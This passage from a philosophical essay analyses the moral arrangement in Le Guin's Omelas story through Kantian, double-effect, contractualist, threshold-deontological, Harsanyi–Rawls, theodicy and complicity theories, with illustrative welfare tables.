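In *Groundwork* (1785), Immanuel Kant objected to using a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the airport, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip and earns money from it. Kant's example of the wrong is a lying promise. The person who believes it "cannot possibly assent" to this treatment, because she does not know what the liar is doing. Kant thought attacks on people's freedom and property were even clearer examples, and the citizens of Omelas attack the child's freedom by locking the door.

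Kant's interpreters have tried to turn this into a test. *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), in *Kantian Review*, describes criteria based on actual, possible or rational consent. The child's treatment seems to fail all of them. The child has not agreed, it cannot stop the citizens by refusing, and it is hard to think of a reason for it to agree. Ronald Green's test is less reliable. He asks whether the person could "impartially accept" the treatment, and Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, remarks that some might think a healthy person could impartially accept dying so that five others could live. If so, an impartial child could presumably accept the cellar for the sake of 99,999 people, and whether the child is wronged would depend on the total after all.

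Kant's rule protects rational beings. The feeble-minded child seems able to reason at least a little, since it tries to bargain by promising to be good if the citizens let it out. Even if someone doubts that this makes the child rational, it is better to extend the rule than to exclude the child, because a rule that protected only people who reason well would also leave out every infant in Omelas.

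### Whether the misery does the work

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, makes the idea of using someone more precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even if we may not cause the same harm as a means to it. Joseph Mangan's formulation requires that the act be good or indifferent in itself, that the agent intend only the good effect, that the bad effect not produce the good one, and that there be a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Defenders of the doctrine may permit the tactical raid but condemn the terror raid.

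One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask what would happen if the victims escaped. The tactical bomber would still destroy the target, but the terror bomber's plan would fail. The citizens of Omelas are in the terror bomber's position, because their happiness depends on the child's misery. Suppose the child carried a deadly plague and the citizens locked it up to avoid catching it. The child might be just as lonely, but nobody would need it to be lonely, so the citizens could pass toys through a hatch and talk to it through the door, kindnesses that the actual terms forbid.

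It is often hard to say what an agent intends. Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber does not need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war is over. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, observes that one person's death or suffering is very rarely strictly necessary to someone else's ends. Agents could therefore almost always escape the doctrine by describing their intentions narrowly enough. The citizens of Omelas cannot use this excuse, because the terms require the child's misery itself.

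In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) proposed a version that does not depend on such descriptions. It covers any choice that deliberately involves people in the agent's plans and harms them as a result, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Quinn called this direct agency and thought it harder to justify than other harmful agency because the agent also presumes, offensively, that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

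Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that a bad attitude cannot be what makes an act wrong. She imagines a surgeon who would happily take one patient's organs to save five, but refrains because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove. He regards the patient as a tool, yet he is right to leave the organs alone. Similarly, a citizen who freed the child only to ruin a rival's vineyard would regard the child as a tool, even while releasing it from the cellar. Reibetanz also considers the view that the wrong lies in the treatment rather than the attitude, and replies that this would make it wrong to benefit people as a means without asking them. A defender of Quinn can answer that his doctrine covers only treatment that harms people.

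A consequentialist might reply that a child in pain does not care whether its pain is useful. That is true, and the child with the plague would want to come out just as much. But we can agree that the two children suffer equally and still think that the citizens need a stronger justification for making a child miserable on purpose. Quinn claims only that direct agency requires a stronger justification than other ways of causing the same harm, and on his view a large enough benefit might provide one.

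### What the citizens could say to the child

Contractualists ask whether people could justify their conduct to everyone it affects. On Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Thomas Nagel, quoted by Chappell and Meissner, suggests comparing objections by looking at each result from each person's point of view and finding the one that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". The child can object to years of misery with no way out, which is a stronger objection than that of any citizen who would lose only some happiness in a rescue. As in Taurek's argument, the citizens cannot add their losses together.

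Contractualists cannot rely on the child's actual agreement. The child is not yet ten, has no understanding of time and speaks less and less, so nobody could explain the terms to it. Even if it agreed, that would not count as consent, because the people asking control its food and sometimes kick it. Its promises to be good suggest that it thinks it is in the cellar as a punishment. A parent may agree to a painful operation for a child's own sake, but has no authority to hand the child over for the benefit of strangers. Somebody has to object on the child's behalf, as a trustee would, and it is hard to imagine any reply from the citizens except that they greatly outnumber the child.

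Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to stop adding up people's claims. Chappell and Meissner repeat one of his examples, in which it would be better to give a million children with cancer five more years of life each than to give one adult fifty, although the adult has more to gain than any single child. This is a good objection to comparing people only one at a time. It does not help the citizens of Omelas much, because the smaller benefits in Parfit's example go to people who are very badly off, whereas in Omelas the child has the most to gain and is also the worst off.

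Contractualists face a more serious difficulty in deciding which objections are reasonable. If the child may object just because nobody should use a child this way, contractualism repeats Kant's rule without explaining it. If only the size of each person's loss counts, a citizen whose daughter would die if the child were rescued might have an objection as strong as the child's. Contractualists can say that the strength of a complaint also depends on how the loss comes about, so that a person made to suffer for other people's benefit has a stronger complaint than a person who goes without a benefit that requires someone else's suffering. That seems plausible, but it relies on the distinction between means and side effects.

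### Vaccination and conscription

Case challenges Kant's rule with two practices that many people accept. Governments distribute effective vaccines although they can predict that a few people will react badly, and they draft people against their will to fight in just wars. If these practices are permissible even when some of the vaccine reactions are fatal, it is not obvious why it would be wrong for the citizens to imprison the child.

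| | Omelas | Vaccination | Conscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | One child, whom everyone knows about | A few recipients, whom nobody can name in advance | All the conscripts, some of whom will die |
| Consent | None | The recipient's or a parent's, unless vaccination is compulsory | None |
| Does the harm produce the benefit? | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Did the victim stand to gain? | No | Usually | Often |

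Vaccination is the easier case. If a disease kills one person in a thousand and a vaccine against it kills one in a million, vaccinating everyone in a city of a million people would cause one death and prevent about a thousand. Each person would have a good reason of their own to take the vaccine, and whoever died would have been unlucky in a gamble that was in their favour. The death would also do nothing for anyone else, and the doctors would be glad if it never happened.

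These features do not always occur together. Suppose that the disease poses no danger to children and the city vaccinates them only to protect their grandparents. If a child died from the vaccine, the death would still be a side effect, but the child would have had nothing to gain from being vaccinated. Many people would hesitate to approve this programme, so whether the victim stood to gain seems to matter in its own right.

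Conscription is more like Omelas, because the army takes people without their consent and uses them. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, point out that Quinn's definition of direct agency would cover even a commander in a justified war who orders troops into a battle where some of them die. Quinn avoids this by applying his doctrine only to acts that would violate somebody's rights anyway, and Fischer and colleagues presume that the commander's orders do not. McMahan makes the same point about summoning someone for jury duty. But Case asks about people who never agreed to be soldiers, and the dispute is over whether drafting them violates their rights.

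McMahan also thinks that Quinn's restriction permits too much. He imagines someone who sends a rich uncle out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. The request violates no right, yet the intention makes it appalling. If McMahan is correct, showing that conscription violates no right would not be enough to justify it.

Better reasons for treating conscripts differently come from how an army uses them. A decent commander wants the soldiers to win and come home, and their deaths usually contribute nothing to the victory. In a just war against an invader, the conscripts also protect themselves and their families. Other people of the same age face similar danger, and the soldiers have weapons, companions and an end date for their service, while the child has none of these. An army that handed one conscript over for the enemy to torture, as a distraction, would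 be much closer to Omelas, and very few people who support the draft would accept that.

Some opponents of Omelas should also oppose conscription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology associates libertarians such as Nozick with a strict version of the rule against using people, which forbids any use of a person's body, labour or talents without consent. Under that rule, a draft is hard to justify even in a just war. People who accept the draft usually do so partly because losing the war would be a disaster, and the citizens of Omelas might try a similar defence.

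### Whether losing a paradise is a catastrophe

Threshold deontologists hold that a moral rule applies until the results of keeping it become bad enough. In the encyclopedia's example, torturing an innocent person may be wrong if it saves two lives but permissible if it saves a thousand. In the simple version of this view, the threshold is the same for every rule. In the sliding-scale version, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it would be very high for the child's years of torment in the cellar. Absolutists such as Kant, who endorsed the saying that we should do justice though the world perish, reject thresholds.

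In the worked example, a rescue takes each citizen from 80 to 50, which is still a good life, and becoming a town with an ordinary festival would not be a catastrophe. The losses add up to nearly three million points, but no single citizen would bear that total. A threshold deontologist who counted totals would have to accept that enough lost festivals could justify tormenting a child. It makes more sense to count only losses that are disastrous for the people who bear them.

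The citizens could answer that falling from 80 to 50 is terrible for people who are used to 80. But it seems fairer to compare 50 with what they would have had if nobody had ever locked up a child. Otherwise, their loss could pass the threshold just because they had grown used to the benefits of a wrong. Sickness and hunger are different because they could make a rescue a catastrophe by any standard, if it would kill many children or make everybody as miserable as the child is now. A threshold deontologist might then have to accept the terms.

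It is also unclear where the threshold should be. Larry Alexander asks why it should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. He adds that if we were one life short of the threshold, it might be permissible to pull another person into danger and then save everybody by killing an innocent person. If the threshold in Omelas were 100,000 citizens facing disaster, keeping the child in the cellar would be wrong with 99,999 citizens but permissible once one more baby was born.

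In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) describes Alexander's basic worry that thresholds save deontology from counterexamples but have no connection with the rest of the theory. Cook, in a thesis defending moderate deontology, another name for the threshold view, argues that we can find thresholds without arbitrariness by consulting people's commonsense intuitions democratically. That would be risky in Omelas, where nearly all the voters benefit from the child's suffering. A more modest defence is that thresholds are vague. Perhaps no single life marks the point at which a wrong becomes a tragic necessity, just as no single lost hair marks the point at which someone becomes bald.

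Vagueness softens Alexander's objection but does not explain why the vague region is where it is. But prioritarians face the same problem as deontologists when they choose how much extra weight to give the child. We can avoid choosing a figure by always following the total or by never allowing a disaster to override the rule, though both have results that are harder to accept than a vague boundary.

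### Four other victims

For all we know, the citizens chose this child by lot. That would make the arrangement less unfair in one way, because nobody could complain of favouritism. But it would reassure few readers, because the child would still suffer as much for other people's benefit and would not have agreed to the draw.

Taking turns changes more. If all 100,000 people in the worked example spent an hour each in the cellar, a full round would take a little over eleven years, and somebody who lived to eighty would serve about seven hours. (This assumes the terms allow turns, since an hour may not be miserable enough.) Everybody would suffer briefly for a much larger benefit in their own life, which removes the complaint about compensation. The city would still be using people's misery, and it might have to compel some of them to serve, but compulsory turns would be more like jury duty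 than like the life of Le Guin's child.

Suppose instead that an adult who understands the terms offers to take the child's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades, and Shelly Kagan's variation in which someone else shoves him onto it. The soldier's body shields his comrades in both cases, so the shove is worse mainly because he did not choose it. Kant might not have approved of the volunteer. The encyclopedia's *Treating Persons as Means* notes his belief that people can treat even themselves merely as a means, for instance by killing themselves, though it adds that it is difficult to see how this works. The volunteer might also change her mind. If she begged to come out after a month, her earlier consent would be a poor excuse for keeping the door locked.

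To test whether using someone is enough to make an arrangement wrong, suppose the terms required only that one child miss the festival each summer and feel disappointed. The child has not consented, and its disappointment produces everyone else's happiness, but most people would probably let the festival go ahead and try to make it up to the child afterwards. That judgment fits a sliding scale better than an absolute rule against using people. It also supports Holbo's view that the suffering is what horrifies us about Omelas. But suffering cannot be the whole explanation, because the child with the plague might suffer just as much, and the citizens could still be right to isolate it.

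## Choosing such a society in advance

A founder of Omelas, unlike the citizens who grew up there, could have chosen an ordinary town instead, and then no child would have gone into the cellar. Several well-known arguments concern the founder's choice and may not apply to people born after it.

### Ivan Karamazov's ticket

In *Rebellion*, a chapter of Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan asks his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, whether he would agree to design human destiny so that people are happy in the end, if the only way to do it were to torture one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. Ivan then asks whether the people he did this for could accept their happiness on such terms and stay happy for ever. Alyosha says he cannot believe they could.

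An architect who refuses prevents the torture, but refusing the happiness afterwards cannot help the child, who is already dead. Most of Ivan's argument is about his own refusal of that later happiness. He considers the religious hope that history will end in a harmony in which everyone sees why the suffering was necessary. He objects by citing reports of cruelty to children, including one about a general who set his hounds on an eight-year-old serf boy in front of the boy's mother. Ivan thinks there can be no harmony unless something atones for that death, but revenge would not help the boy and hell would only add suffering. The mother may forgive the general for her own grief, but she has no right to forgive him for what her son went through. The harmony would therefore rest on suffering that nobody had atoned for, and anyone who enjoyed it would be accepting that suffering in exchange.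 Without denying God, Ivan refuses to take part and will "most respectfully return Him the ticket".

Ivan suspects that if he lived to see the mother embrace the general, he too might cry out that God is just, so he hurries to return his ticket before that can happen. Most of the young people of Omelas weep over the child and later accept the terms, which shows why he might worry. But a change of mind is not always corruption, and Ivan might come to understand something that he does not understand now. He admits that he would keep his indignation "even if I were wrong".

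When Ivan asks who has the right to forgive, Alyosha answers that one Being can forgive everything, because He gave His own innocent blood. Christians believe that Christ suffered willingly, but the child in Omelas did not volunteer, so the citizens cannot use this answer. Knapp also points out that Ivan holds God responsible for the bargain and can hand his ticket back to Him, whereas James presents the bargain about the lost soul only as an offer. Omelas resembles James's version, and those who leave have nobody to return a ticket to.

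Ivan never explains what would happen to everyone else if the architect refused. If they would have decent lives anyway, Alyosha's refusal is easy to defend. But if the cruelty in Ivan's reports would continue, the architect would be sparing one child and leaving many others to suffer.

### Choosing without knowing who you would be

Alyosha knows that he would not be the tortured child. Some philosophers and economists think it is fairer to ask what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, proposes that a person judges two societies morally by choosing between them as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society they chose. A rational chooser would then pick the society with the higher average welfare, because that average is the chooser's expected welfare.

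The table applies this to the invented city of 100,000. One row uses Holbo's supposition that the children in the cellar are replaced one after another. It is based on a new child entering every ten years and citizens living to eighty, which gives 12,500 births for each child the city locks up.

| Society | Chance of being the child | Expected welfare | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelas with one child | 1 in 100,000 | 79.99 | −1,000 |
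| Omelas with a new child every ten years | 1 in 12,500 | 79.91 | −1,000 |
| Omelas after a rescue | 1 in 100,000 | 50.00 | 5 |
| A town that never had the terms | None | 50.00 | 50 |

Harsanyi's chooser accepts Omelas, even if one child after another must suffer. When the population is fixed, the option with the highest average welfare also has the highest total welfare, so the method gives utilitarians a new argument for their verdict without changing it.

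The verdict depends heavily on the figure of −1,000. Harsanyi measures how much something matters to people by the risks they would take to get or avoid it. On that scale, the invented figures imply that someone with an ordinary life at 50 would accept a 1 in 36 chance of the cellar if they were otherwise certain of a life in Omelas at 80. Few readers would accept a risk close to that. A person who would accept no more than one chance in a million would have to rate the child's life at about −30 million, and Omelas would then be the worse choice by Harsanyi's method. He could still reply that people accept small risks of terrible injury whenever they drive to a party, so one chance in 100,000 may not be too much for a lifetime of happiness.

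Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own place, but his choosers know less than Harsanyi's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Harsanyi's chooser knows everything about the people in a society except which of them he is. Rawls's parties, the imaginary people who choose principles of justice, know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing particular about themselves or their society. Rawls wanted them to judge a society without taking for granted the desires it had produced in its members. He argued that they would compare societies by their worst positions, a rule called maximin. In the table, the worst position is −1,000 in Omelas and 50 in the ordinary town, so they would refuse Omelas.

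Harsanyi thought maximin absurd. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin you should take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought people who follow the rule act as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. He also argued that anyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had given the worst-off person's interests undue priority. A father in the ordinary town might have this complaint if his daughter died of an illness that nobody catches in Omelas.

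In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. He defended it for cases in which people cannot reliably estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a minimum they can guarantee, and face some outcomes they could hardly accept. Omelas has an unacceptable outcome, and an ordinary life at 50 is arguably a satisfactory minimum. But anyone who knows that one person in 100,000 will be the suffering child can work out the odds. Rawls's parties do not know this, and Harsanyi could fairly ask why they should choose without knowing such an important fact.

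Rawls had another argument that does not depend on the odds. People should agree only to what they could stick to if things turned out badly for them, and he doubted that anyone could agree in good faith to lose their freedom for life so that others might have more. This seems right about Omelas, where the child begs to come out. It is hard to imagine anyone sincerely promising to stay in the cellar without protest.

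The two also disagreed about Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Rawls thought that giving priority to the worst off expressed this rule. Harsanyi replied that the rule forbids using someone's mind or body to serve others without proper concern for that person's own interests. A doctor who gives the only dose of an antibiotic to the patient it will help most does not use the other patient. This is a good objection to Rawls, but the child in the cellar is clearly being used in the way Harsanyi says the rule forbids, and his own method allows this.

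### Whether a gamble binds the loser

Rawls imagined a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness, and that he would have chosen a society run on that principle even at the risk of being a slave. Rawls thought the slaves should answer that people in a fair position would have refused the principle. He thought it would be a mistake for them to object that they never agreed to the gamble, because his own theory also relies on an agreement that nobody has actually made.

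The citizens of Omelas could make the slaveholder's speech to the child. If Harsanyi is right, they could truthfully say that an impartial person would have taken the gamble. But the child never took it, so they cannot accuse the child of breaking a promise by asking to come out. An imaginary choice does not create a promise, though it may show that an arrangement is impartial. Harsanyi does not need a promise, because he uses the choice only to work out which society is better.

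Suppose instead that the founders actually agree to draw lots. The arrangement is in everyone's interest before the draw, but terrible for one of them afterwards. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses which of these moments matters in deciding whether a policy is justifiable to everyone. Johann Frick thinks it is the moment before the draw, because we can then tell each person, including the eventual loser, that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

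Rüger objects with a story about a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box made of weak glass, which will kill the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, which will leave their occupants alive but disfigured. An unharmed life has a welfare of 10, a disfigured one 9.5, and death 0. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected welfare is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you may let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make this permissible. The example is persuasive, since shooting at the weak box is certain to kill one person in either version. Founders who have not yet drawn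 lots are in much the same position, because they know that someone will be in the cellar.

Even people who agree with Frick may think we owe something to those who lose such gambles. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that his approach cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, suggests counting both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they live with. In Omelas nobody can compensate the child who loses, because the terms forbid even a single kind word.

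If the victim must be a child, as everyone in Omelas seems to assume, adult founders could not be chosen in the lottery themselves. They would be risking only other people's lives, including those of their own children.

### A creator who walks away

In *Sterba's Logical Argument from Evil and the God Who Walks Away from Omelas*, Erik Wielenberg (2022) applies the Omelas question to God's choice about what to create. He revises James Sterba's argument that a perfectly good and all-powerful God could not permit the horrors we see around us. Wielenberg is concerned with suffering so bad that it makes a person's life worse than no life at all, unless some vastly greater good outweighs it. God faces an "Omelas situation" if every world He could create that includes creatures who freely love Him also includes at least one creature who suffers in this way and never receives such a good.

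Even an all-powerful God cannot make people choose something freely. If certain people would turn to Him only in a world with terrible evils, He cannot change that fact, and He may be unable to create some worlds that we can imagine.

Wielenberg argues that a morally perfect God in this situation would create no free creatures. Giving one creature a ruined life so that many others could have eternal happiness would be deeply unfair and would treat that creature as a pawn. Wielenberg allows that sacrificing some people for others might be permissible. But a perfect being must do more than avoid wrongdoing, and if God loves each person individually, He must be good to each of them. He may therefore permit life-ruining suffering only to give the sufferer a vastly greater good that He can achieve in no other way.

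Wielenberg thinks this leaves believers with a dilemma. If some ruined lives never receive such a good, there is no perfect God. If they all do, anyone who tortures a child guarantees that child an enormous benefit, and we would have a powerful reason to torture children. Believers could reply that God offers the same good to everybody, so torture adds only pain. But they would have to explain why God permits the pain when the good does not depend on it.

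Adam Lloyd Johnson, in *A Divine Love Theodicy*, defends God by changing the principle. He thinks it is enough for God to offer each sufferer the outweighing good, a loving relationship with God and others, and to leave them free to refuse. On his view, if someone's suffering is never outweighed, that is ultimately their own choice. Johnson says the comparison with Omelas fails because the child in the story never had such a choice. His reply has some force for adults who understand what they are refusing, but much less for a young child with a damaged mind. Johnson acknowledges in a note that defences like his face an important question about how babies, children who die young and people with mental disabilities exercise freedom.

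### Ordinary cities and ordinary parents

Le Guin's terms require that the victim's misery produce everyone else's happiness, but Wielenberg's definition does not. Every available world contains a ruined life, but the other creatures' happiness may not depend on it. A God who created such a world might be more like officials who approve a vaccine knowing that someone will react badly than like the citizens who lock the door. The comparison with a pawn does not fit that case, although the result may still be unfair.

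If unfairness is enough to condemn the creator, it seems to condemn ordinary founders and parents too. Suppose that one baby in 100,000 will have a life of pain that no doctor can relieve. Each couple who have a child take a tiny risk, but the founders of a city that will see a million births can expect about ten such lives. Few people would conclude that nobody should found cities or have children. Wielenberg can answer that his principle describes a perfect being, and parents do not have to be perfect. Parents also usually take the risk hoping that the child will have a good life, so they are not giving it a bad life for someone else's benefit. If things go badly, they can comfort the child and look for a cure.

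The comparison is awkward for opponents of Omelas too, because an ordinary town may contain more misery of the worst kind. Suppose illness leaves two children there at −1,000 while everyone else is at 50. The worst position is now the same in both places. Rawls preferred to settle such ties by comparing the second-worst positions, which are −1,000 in the town and 80 in Omelas, so maximin now favours Omelas, as does Harsanyi's average. Rawls could still object that Omelas takes away the child's liberty, which he would not trade for other people's prosperity. Anyone who would rather found the town needs a reason of this sort, and the best one is that nobody there makes the two children ill or needs them to stay ill.

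### Inheriting the terms

A citizen might say that she would never have founded Omelas but was born there and has to start from where she is. Her position does differ from a founder's. Founders who choose an ordinary town take nothing away from anybody, while citizens who end the arrangement take health and good harvests from people who have built their lives around them. The child has also changed, so a rescuer can raise it only to 5, whereas a founder could have left it with a normal life at 50. This second difference is small, since founding Omelas leaves the child 1,050 points worse off than choosing an ordinary town would, and keeping it in the cellar leaves it 1,005 points worse off than rescuing it would.

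The citizens have also inherited less of the arrangement than it may seem. Its terms may be centuries old, but this child is not yet ten and once lived outside the cellar. Somebody probably put it there within the last ten years, when most of today's adults were already living in the city. If Holbo is right that one child follows another, somebody will have to do the same again. The next child will presumably be healthy when it is chosen, so the people who choose it will not be able to say that it is too damaged to enjoy its freedom. They will be doing to that child what the founders did to the first one, for the same benefits.

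Even when no new child is being chosen, the citizens who keep the child locked up do more than inherit the arrangement. Someone who inherits a house with a prisoner in the cellar becomes a jailer if he understands the situation and keeps the door locked because the prisoner is useful to him. He may be less to blame than the kidnapper, who could easily have left the victim alone, but the prisoner has a complaint against them both. The child likewise has a complaint against the citizens who choose it, lock the door and deliver the food. Most people in Omelas do none of these things, so their share of the blame depends on what makes someone complicit in a wrong that others carry out.

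## What makes a citizen complicit

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong committed mainly by someone else or by a whole group. Philosophers disagree about how a person comes to share that responsibility, and six people from the story are useful for comparing their answers. A keeper fills the child's bowl and kicks the child to make it stand. A visitor looks into the cellar and says nothing. Another citizen knows about the child but has never gone to see it. A flute player of nine or ten sits at the edge of the festival crowd and may not yet know about the child. A traveller has come by train from another town to enjoy the festival. The last person has walked out through the gates for good. The comparison assumes that the treatment of the child is wrong.

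### Contributing to another person's wrong

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that accomplices always contribute causally to a wrong, but do so through the principal, the person who commits it. A man who pays a hitman causes his enemy's death, but the hitman is the killer. Gardner makes the same distinction when people fail to act. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food has killed her, while a parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning her is at most complicit in the killing. By this test the keeper is a principal, which is worse than being complicit.

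The keeper might say that somebody else would do the job if he resigned. Gardner considers the same excuse from an arms dealer. Other dealers' sales could justify his own only if he sold weapons to prevent theirs, and he plainly does not. By the same condition, a citizen who kept quiet to protect her own harvests cannot later defend herself by pointing to other people's sick children.

Gardner sees no general rule that excuses people who merely fail to prevent a wrong. He thinks everyone has reason to care about wrongs whoever commits them, though we are usually better placed to prevent our own. That could make nearly every adult in Omelas complicit, because they are unusually well placed to stop a wrong. But Gardner also believes we must settle some questions of justification before calling anyone an accomplice. If the harm that freeing the child would do to the city justifies leaving the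 child in the cellar, a citizen who does nothing is not complicit.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin developed a more detailed causal account in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). As Corey Katz (2023) explains in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, they think an accomplice must voluntarily do something that contributes to the principal's wrong. She must also know, or be someone who should know, that the principal is doing wrong and that her act will contribute. Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, lists the four factors they use to grade her blame:

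- how bad the principal's wrong is;
- how responsible she is for contributing, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the principal's act was wrong;
- how much she contributed, which depends on how central her act was, how close it was to the wrong, whether she could undo it, whether she repeated it, whether she helped with the planning, and whether she and the principal responded to each other;
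- how far she shared the principal's purpose.

A farmer might deliver the child's corn meal every week. His help is close to the wrong and repeated, but he did not plan anything and the keepers could easily replace him. If he hates the arrangement, he is less to blame than a farmer who approves of it. He is still complicit, because disapproving of wrongdoing is, according to Lepora and Goodin, the least we should expect of anyone.

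Lepora and Goodin also describe four "conceptual cousins" of complicity, which normally involve no causal contribution. People connive at a wrong when they deliberately overlook it, and condone it when they pardon it. They may also consort with wrongdoers by regularly spending time with them, or stand so close to them that they seem to agree. Lawford-Smith counts conniving and condoning as kinds of complicity, while the online summary *What is complicity?* treats all four as shady relationships that fall short of it. A citizen who knows about the child and does nothing worse than look away may therefore be complicit under Lawford-Smith's classification but not under the summary's.

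### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz denies that complicity requires any causal contribution. Herlinde Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his Complicity Principle, under which someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference" they make. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The raid was so large that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. But each crew intended to do its part towards a collective end, which Kutz calls a participatory intention. Under his principle, each airman is therefore accountable for what they did together.

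In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz says this intention meets a "threshold condition", which makes a person accountable in some form but doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* compares an airman on the raid with someone who was at home in Iowa. The airman should regret the raid, remember it and examine his own conduct, and something would be wrong with him if he didn't care what happened just because he had no effect on the number of deaths.

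Gardner and Kutz disagree most clearly about unnecessary help. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz imagines someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first breaks. The burglar never needs them. Gardner would call this a failed attempt to assist unless the spare tools affected the burglar in some way, whereas Kutz thinks the helper is an accomplice to the burglary. A substitute keeper who waited on the cellar stairs every day in case the regular keeper fell ill would be in a similar position. Kutz's verdict seems better, because the substitute has joined the project of keeping the child locked up, even if nobody ever calls on him.

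People often deny that they intended to take part. Kutz describes Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who works on technology with likely military uses in a lab funded by the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that he relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution they work for. A keeper who sincerely said "I only bring the food" would still fail this test, because his job is to keep the child alive and miserable on half a bowl a day.

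### When silence counts as acceptance

The young people who visit the cellar weep and rage at home, and then say nothing in public. They may not mean their silence as support, and speaking up might not change anyone's mind. Donohue's *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* discusses a similar case, in which a board member knows that his company is doing something seriously wrong and tells nobody. He seems complicit even if he neither wants the wrong to continue nor helps to cause it.

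Donohue argues that we have duties concerning other people's moral reasoning, including a duty to take reasonable care that our conduct does not create or confirm false beliefs in others. Failing in such a duty with regard to someone's wrongdoing is enough to make us complicit in it. Donohue applies this to actions as well as words. A getaway driver acts as though the robbery were permissible, even if she believes it is wrong. Citizens who dance at the festival could likewise be acting as though the terms were permissible, and each cheerful dancer makes it easier for the others to believe that the terms are acceptable.

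Donohue draws on the work of the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that the duty to object depends on a person's social standing and on what other people are doing, but not on whether the objection is likely to succeed. A respected elder of Omelas would therefore be more to blame for staying silent than a twelve-year-old girl who saw the child last week.

Complicity does not seem to work this way in every case, although Donohue hopes to show that it does. If the farmer delivered the corn meal secretly at night, he would not mislead anybody about whether the terms were acceptable. Yet he would be just as complicit as if he delivered it in daylight, because the meal would be used the same way. So silence can make a citizen complicit, but it does not explain every case of complicity.

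### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, proposes a kind of responsibility that does not depend on fault. She contrasts it with the "liability model", which looks for people whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm, so that we can blame them, punish them or make them pay compensation. That model works for a factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers, but Young thinks it is not enough for structural injustice, in which many people follow accepted rules and together leave others at constant risk of domination or deprivation.

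Her example is the clothing industry. One American retailer used more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, often through several layers of subcontractors. Factory owners say competition forces them to keep wages low, and governments say they would lose the factories if they enforced higher standards. Both excuses may be partly true, but the workers suffer in the meantime.

Under Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to help change those processes. Holding some people responsible does not absolve the others. Young questions conditions that people usually accept as normal, and focuses more on preventing future harm than on punishing past harm. She argues that people can fulfill their shared responsibility only through collective action.

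Young's model suits the citizen who merely knows about the child. We can ask her to work for change without proving that she caused the child's suffering. But Young developed the model for outcomes that nobody directs, whereas the keepers lock the door on purpose, so Young would apply the liability model to them as well. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her approach can make us underestimate blame, as with American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. The objection is fair in Omelas too, because most adults there have thought about the terms and decided to accept them, which goes beyond following a habit.

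### The six people compared

| Person | Causal contribution | Intentional participation | Silence | Social connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper | A principal | Accountable | Acts as though the terms were acceptable | Must help to change the terms, and deserves blame as well |
| The visitor who says nothing | Complicit, unless justified | Complicit if she keeps quiet for the city's sake | Complicit | Responsible |
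| The citizen who merely knows | Depends on whether failing to prevent is enough | Only if she means to do her part | Complicit if she should have objected | Responsible |
| The flute player, if he does not know | No | No | No | Not yet |
| The traveller | Not if he does not know | No, unless he joins in keeping the terms | Complicit if he knows and celebrates anyway | Slightly responsible, if he knows |
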